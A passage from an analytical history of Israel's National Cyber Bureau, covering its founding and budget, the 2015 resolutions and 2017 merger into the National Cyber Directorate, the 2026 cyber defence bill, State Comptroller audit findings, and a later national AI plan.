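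Tabansky gives the largest figure, NIS 2.5 billion over five years, or about 500 million a year. The task force had asked for NIS 1.5 billion of public money. With the private investment it hoped for, the total was about 2.3 billion, so Tabansky's figure may be the cost of the whole plan, public and private. The four programmes listed above come to NIS 138 million, and other ministries were partners in all of them. Staff, the situation room and any secret projects would add to this, but the listed total is still far below 500 million a year. The 2.5 billion was therefore probably a planning figure for the whole country rather than the Bureau's own budget.

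### Who founded the Bureau

Biographies of Ben-Israel, including Cyber Week's, credit him with founding the Bureau. Others credit Eviatar Matania. When Matania left in 2017, Netanyahu said that "Eviatar established the bureau" (Prime Minister's Office, *PM Netanyahu to appoint new head of the national cybersecurity agency*, 2017), and The Jerusalem Post called Matania its founder. The Jerusalem Post had earlier reported that Netanyahu ordered the Bureau's creation.

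Ben-Israel headed the task force that proposed the Bureau, but he never headed the Bureau. People confused the two roles early on. A photograph caption in the army journal *Maarachot* describes Netanyahu announcing, in May 2011, a cyber headquarters headed by Ben-Israel.

Ben-Israel has a good claim to the idea of the Bureau, though "proposed" describes his role more accurately than "founded". His task force recommended the Bureau, the resolution names him as the source of its work plan, and his council was responsible for promoting the plan until the Bureau opened. But the cabinet created the Bureau, and the deputy director-general of the Prime Minister's Office was responsible for setting it up, with three initial posts. Matania then turned it into a working organisation.

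## How the results were judged and what replaced the Bureau

Two years after the Bureau was founded, Israel still had no body responsible for defending most civilian computers, and the Bureau and the Shin Bet disagreed about who should do it. The Shin Bet had a practical case because Re'em already had trained staff, access to intelligence and a decade of experience with critical systems. But companies might hesitate to report a break-in to a security service, and the service would have gained access to far more civilian networks.

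Netanyahu decided in September 2014 to create a new cyber defense authority. In the Government of Israel's *New National Authority for Operative Cyber Defense* (2014), he compared this to creating an air force and said that Israel should not rely on existing agencies. He told Matania to bring the plan to the security cabinet within 60 days. The full government approved it in two resolutions on 15 February 2015.

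### The resolutions of 2015

Resolution 2444 created the National Cyber Security Authority in the Prime Minister's Office. This was the operational body that the task force had proposed in recommendation 1b. It would run the national defence against attacks as they happened, operate an assistance centre (the national CERT) that any organisation could turn to, hold exercises, and write a national doctrine for cyber defence.

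The Government of Israel also ordered a national system for detecting attacks and sharing warnings, which appears to derive from the national defence shell. This time ministers addressed basic rights by giving the Bureau 90 days to propose what information the system could collect and how to protect it. The Attorney General had to approve the proposal. These requirements did not limit the defence establishment's own monitoring.

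Resolution 2443, the Government of Israel's *Advancing National Regulation and Governmental Leadership in Cyber Security* (2015), assigned existing ministries to supervise their own sectors, so that companies would not face another regulator. Each ministry with regulatory powers over exposed organisations would set up a cyber unit. The health ministry's unit, for example, would guide hospitals, and the Authority would guide the unit.

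Ministries also had to improve their own defences by spending at least 8% of their computing budgets on security, or 6% with special approval, and by bringing their headquarters up to an international security standard within two years. The new unit that would guide them started with four posts and NIS 1.5 million for 2015. The Bureau only had to examine the idea of a certification laboratory, which recommendation 4b had proposed.

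### From two bodies to one

The Authority and the Bureau were at first separate units within the National Cyber Directorate. Buky Carmeli, the head of the Authority, was fully responsible for operations. Matania remained responsible for policy, research and industry, but as head of the Directorate he also approved the Authority's work plans.

Separation probably protected the Bureau's long-term work, since an office that deals with attacks every day can easily neglect research and training. It also let the government build an operational body without reorganising the Bureau. But it left Carmeli answering for operations under plans that someone else had to approve. Ministers had treated the structure as provisional from the start. They gave it until the end of 2017, after which an advisory committee would recommend a permanent one.

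The Authority spent much of that time getting started. The State Comptroller found that its head took office almost a year after the resolution, and that by January 2016 the Bureau had still not proposed a full organisational structure, which was due in March 2015. The government let the Authority hire professional staff without public tenders because the posts were urgent and required security clearance. The Comptroller objected that this gave too little weight to the Authority's civilian character, that filling most of the posts would take a long time anyway, and that open competition would have produced more candidates.

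In December 2017 the government merged the two bodies into a Directorate. Yigal Unna, who had led a division of the Shin Bet, became its first head. Putting policy and operations under one person solved the problem of divided responsibility, but it also meant that the agency advising the prime minister on national defence was largely reporting on its own work.

The Shin Bet never gave up all its civilian duties. Resolution 2444 called for a plan to move the protection of critical systems to the Authority within three years, but the Bureau missed the August 2015 deadline for presenting it. The Directorate eventually took over most of the organisations on the critical list. According to Rachel Aridor Hershkowitz and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute (2026), the Shin Bet still supervises some of them, the Ministry of Defence's security department supervises certain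 defence contractors, and the Directorate supervises the rest.

### The missing law

The Directorate has some statutory powers, but it has mostly worked without a law of its own. A 1998 law on security in public bodies lets it instruct most of the critical organisations. In December 2023 the Knesset added a temporary law on severe attacks against digital and hosting companies, and extended it several times, at least until November 2025. By August 2024 the Directorate had used it to give binding instructions in a handful of cases. Most of its other work is based on government resolutions, which can direct ministries but cannot require a private company to protect its computers.

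In February 2015, ministers asked for a draft cyber law within six months. In January 2024, Netanyahu set another deadline, for that April, but ministries were still arguing over the text in June 2025. In 2026, the government was making its third attempt in recent years at such a law, according to law.co.il's *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (2026).

The government finally published its National Cyber Defence Bill, *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית* (Government of Israel, 2026), in May 2026. It passed its first reading on 8 June, according to the law firm Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026). Nobody voted against it, The Jerusalem Post reported in *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran* (2026), but it still needed committee work and two more readings. On 13 July, Globes reported in *ברוב של 63 ח"כים* (2026) that the Knesset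 was about to dissolve and the coalition was rushing to pass other laws. The bill therefore probably had not become law by late 2026, although a new Knesset can take up a bill that has passed its first reading.

Under the bill, ministries would supervise "essential" organisations in their sectors, and the Directorate would guide the ministries' cyber units. An essential organisation would have to meet a minimum standard and report significant attacks. If it suffered a severe attack and did not respond adequately, officials could act directly on its computers, for example by scanning for hostile code, deleting it, installing software or disconnecting machines. One infected supplier can damage many customers, so the need for these powers is clear, but they would also give the state access to private systems without the owner's agreement.

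Most of the argument has been over how much power to concentrate in the Directorate. Aridor Hershkowitz and Shwartz Altshuler opposed the 2018 draft because it would have made the Directorate a regulator above all others. They think the 2026 draft gets the balance about right, with ministries supervising in normal times and the Directorate taking a larger role in severe attacks. They also reject the complaint that it would seriously harm industry, because many Israeli technology companies already have to meet similar European rules.

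They still wanted the Directorate to be more transparent and more independent of the ministries it regulates. They also wanted ministers to have less power to decide alone, because private companies might trade favours with them. The draft did not list finance and insurance among its sectors, and it exempted ministries and local authorities from the fines that companies would face.

The deadline for reporting attacks is also disputed. Essential organisations would have to report an attack immediately if it could cause grave damage, while other democracies often allow 24 to 72 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Directorate justifies this by citing the growing number of attacks. The duty would still not cover much of the private sector, especially smaller companies, so the law would only partly close the gap that the task force found in 2011. The bill also keeps the exemption for the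 special bodies and extends it to the Directorate itself.

### Industry and research

The industry grew a great deal after 2011. The Directorate reported that Israeli security companies raised $8.8 billion in more than 100 deals in 2021, and put that year's exports at about $11 billion. These figures come from an agency whose job included promoting the industry, and 2021 was an exceptional year for technology investment worldwide.

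The programme probably caused a fairly small part of this growth, at least through direct funding. Israel already had about 150 security companies in 2009, and the army's technical units were already training people who later founded more. Kidma, the Bureau's main programme for companies, came to about $11 million a year, and private investors put in hundreds of times as much in 2021.

The programme may have helped indirectly. Government attention made the field more visible to foreign investors and customers, and a small early grant can matter a lot to a new company. But these effects are hard to separate from those of rising world demand, and nobody can know how the field would have developed with the same army and companies but no Bureau.

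The case for a large effect on research is stronger, because the task force had found few specialists and the universities depended more on public money. The Bureau helped establish research centres at six universities, including Tel Aviv, Ben-Gurion and the Technion. The ministers had asked the higher education authorities to consider only one centre.

Ben-Israel, Matania, Housen-Couriel and Tabansky, who wrote this history, know the decisions well, but they are judging their own project or that of close colleagues. The Comptroller's audits are better evidence on whether the defences worked, because the Comptroller had access to the agencies' documents and no part in the original plan.

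### Was Israel in the top five?

No ranking settles whether Israel met the target for 2015. Israel tied for sixth with several other countries in the closest one in time, the International Telecommunication Union's first Global Cybersecurity Index, for 2014. It was outside the top ten in the 2017, 2018 and 2020 editions. The index measures commitments such as laws, agencies, training and international cooperation, so a country with excellent engineers but no cyber law can score badly.

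Other rankings come closer to measuring power. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies compared 15 countries, placing only the United States in its first tier and Israel among seven countries in the second. A 2020 Harvard index, which combined countries' capabilities with their apparent intentions, ranked Israel outside the top ten. Secrecy makes such comparisons difficult, particularly for Israel, where the most capable organisations publish very little.

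Israel would rank near the top by investment or exports per person, and supporters of the programme can reasonably point to that. But the task force never chose a measure, so supporters can pick the one that suits them after the fact.

### What the auditors found

In the audit of 2013–2015, the Comptroller credited the Bureau with widening and deepening the government's work on cyber security, but also found that it had not finished mapping Israel's civilian networks and had no timetable for doing so. The Bureau therefore could not say which civilian organisations needed protection, or how much they needed. Ministers received no alternative to the proposed division of responsibility before they voted in 2015, and the Comptroller thought the resulting text was unclear about who had authority over what.

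Even the older system had gaps. By December 2014, the steering committee created in 2002 had not reported to ministers on the state of critical systems, although it was supposed to. Some organisations on the list were also slow to meet the Shin Bet's security requirements.

Aridor Hershkowitz and Shwartz Altshuler cite a Comptroller's report of January 2024, which found that 55% of ministries and critical organisations were not following the Directorate's method for checking suppliers. It also found that 41% had not audited the security of their important suppliers in the previous three years. An audit report from May 2023 found that the population authority was not adequately protecting a database of millions of people's facial images.

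The war that began in October 2023 was the broadest test. The State Comptroller's *היערכות המדינה לאירועי סייבר* (June 2026) audited the state's preparations and its performance in the war, but the Knesset published only parts of it for security reasons. The Directorate had warned before the war that defences in some sectors were inadequate, and in October 2024 its head again called the economy's level of defence unsatisfactory.

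Many of the failures were in the routine work that Resolution 3611 had assigned to the Bureau. The Directorate had not validated the national threat of reference over the years or kept its plan for managing a national crisis up to date. Israel held no national cyber exercise in the six years before the war. When exercises resumed in November 2024 and March 2025, no ministers took part.

Ministers generally paid little attention to cyber security. In the decade before the war and up to June 2025, the security cabinet held one meeting devoted to it, in 2018, though the subject also came up in wider discussions such as annual intelligence assessments. The Directorate sent none of the required half-yearly reports on critical systems between 2020 and June 2025. Placing the Bureau directly under the prime minister was meant to give cyber security political weight, but it did not guarantee that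 the cabinet would discuss it.

Eight ministry cyber units were operating. The Comptroller praised three of them but found serious weaknesses in some of the others. The Directorate could only make recommendations to the units, and it could not check whether they followed them. These limits resulted from the 2015 decision to work through existing regulators before passing a law to support them.

The Comptroller also sent a questionnaire to 21 important organisations, including ministries, universities and local authorities. On the state of their preparations before the war:

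- 7 scored 60 or less out of 100 for basic arrangements, such as having a cyber officer and a crisis team
- 18 had gaps in analysing threats and risks
- 20 had at least one gap in planning how to handle an attack
- 2 had no system for monitoring attacks, which they said they had since corrected

The Directorate objected that the 21 organisations were not a representative sample, that they faced different rules, and that the Comptroller had ignored other protections that could make up for a missing one. The Comptroller replied that it had meant to give a general picture, and that the Directorate had also left out such protections in its own survey of hundreds of organisations. The Directorate is right that the percentages are weak evidence about the whole economy, but the findings that exercises, reports and cabinet meetings were missing do not depend on the sample.

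A stronger defence of the system is the Directorate and the Shin Bet's statement to the Comptroller that no cyber attack had significantly harmed the economy between the start of the war and June 2025. Yossi Karadi, who now heads the Directorate, made a similar claim about the whole three years in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces thousands of cyberattacks as Iran turns to AI* (2026), though he tells his staff each morning that the attackers might succeed tomorrow.

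This is real evidence in the Directorate's favour, given how hard Iran and its allies were trying, but it depends a good deal on what counts as significant. In November 2023 attackers broke into Signature-IT, which hosted websites and online shops, and used it to disrupt large businesses and government bodies. The State Archives' website was only partly restored two years later. Another group stole medical data from Ziv hospital in Safed and claimed to have 700,000 documents. Attacks also shut down municipal services. The Directorate estimated in 2024 that cyber attacks were costing the economy NIS 12 billion a year.

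In 2011 the task force had found the largest gap in hospitals, local authorities and ordinary companies. The national infrastructure on the critical list seems to have held up better, although some of those organisations also had only a limited ability to cope with attackers before the war. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from better supervision rather than money, luck or the attackers' limits.

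### The same method for artificial intelligence

Netanyahu was impressed enough by the cyber review to repeat the approach. In 2018 he asked Ben-Israel and Matania for a national plan on artificial intelligence, which they called the national initiative on intelligent systems. They again brought together many experts from universities, industry and the defence establishment, divided them into working groups, and aimed to put Israel among the world's top five countries in the field.

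They published their report in 2020 and asked for billions of shekels over five years, well above the public cost of the cyber plan. The timing was poor because Israel held four elections between April 2019 and March 2021, and the government never passed a budget for 2020.

The government did not adopt the AI plan as a whole. Telem, a forum of the state's main research funders, had another committee prepare a more modest programme, which the government then funded in stages.
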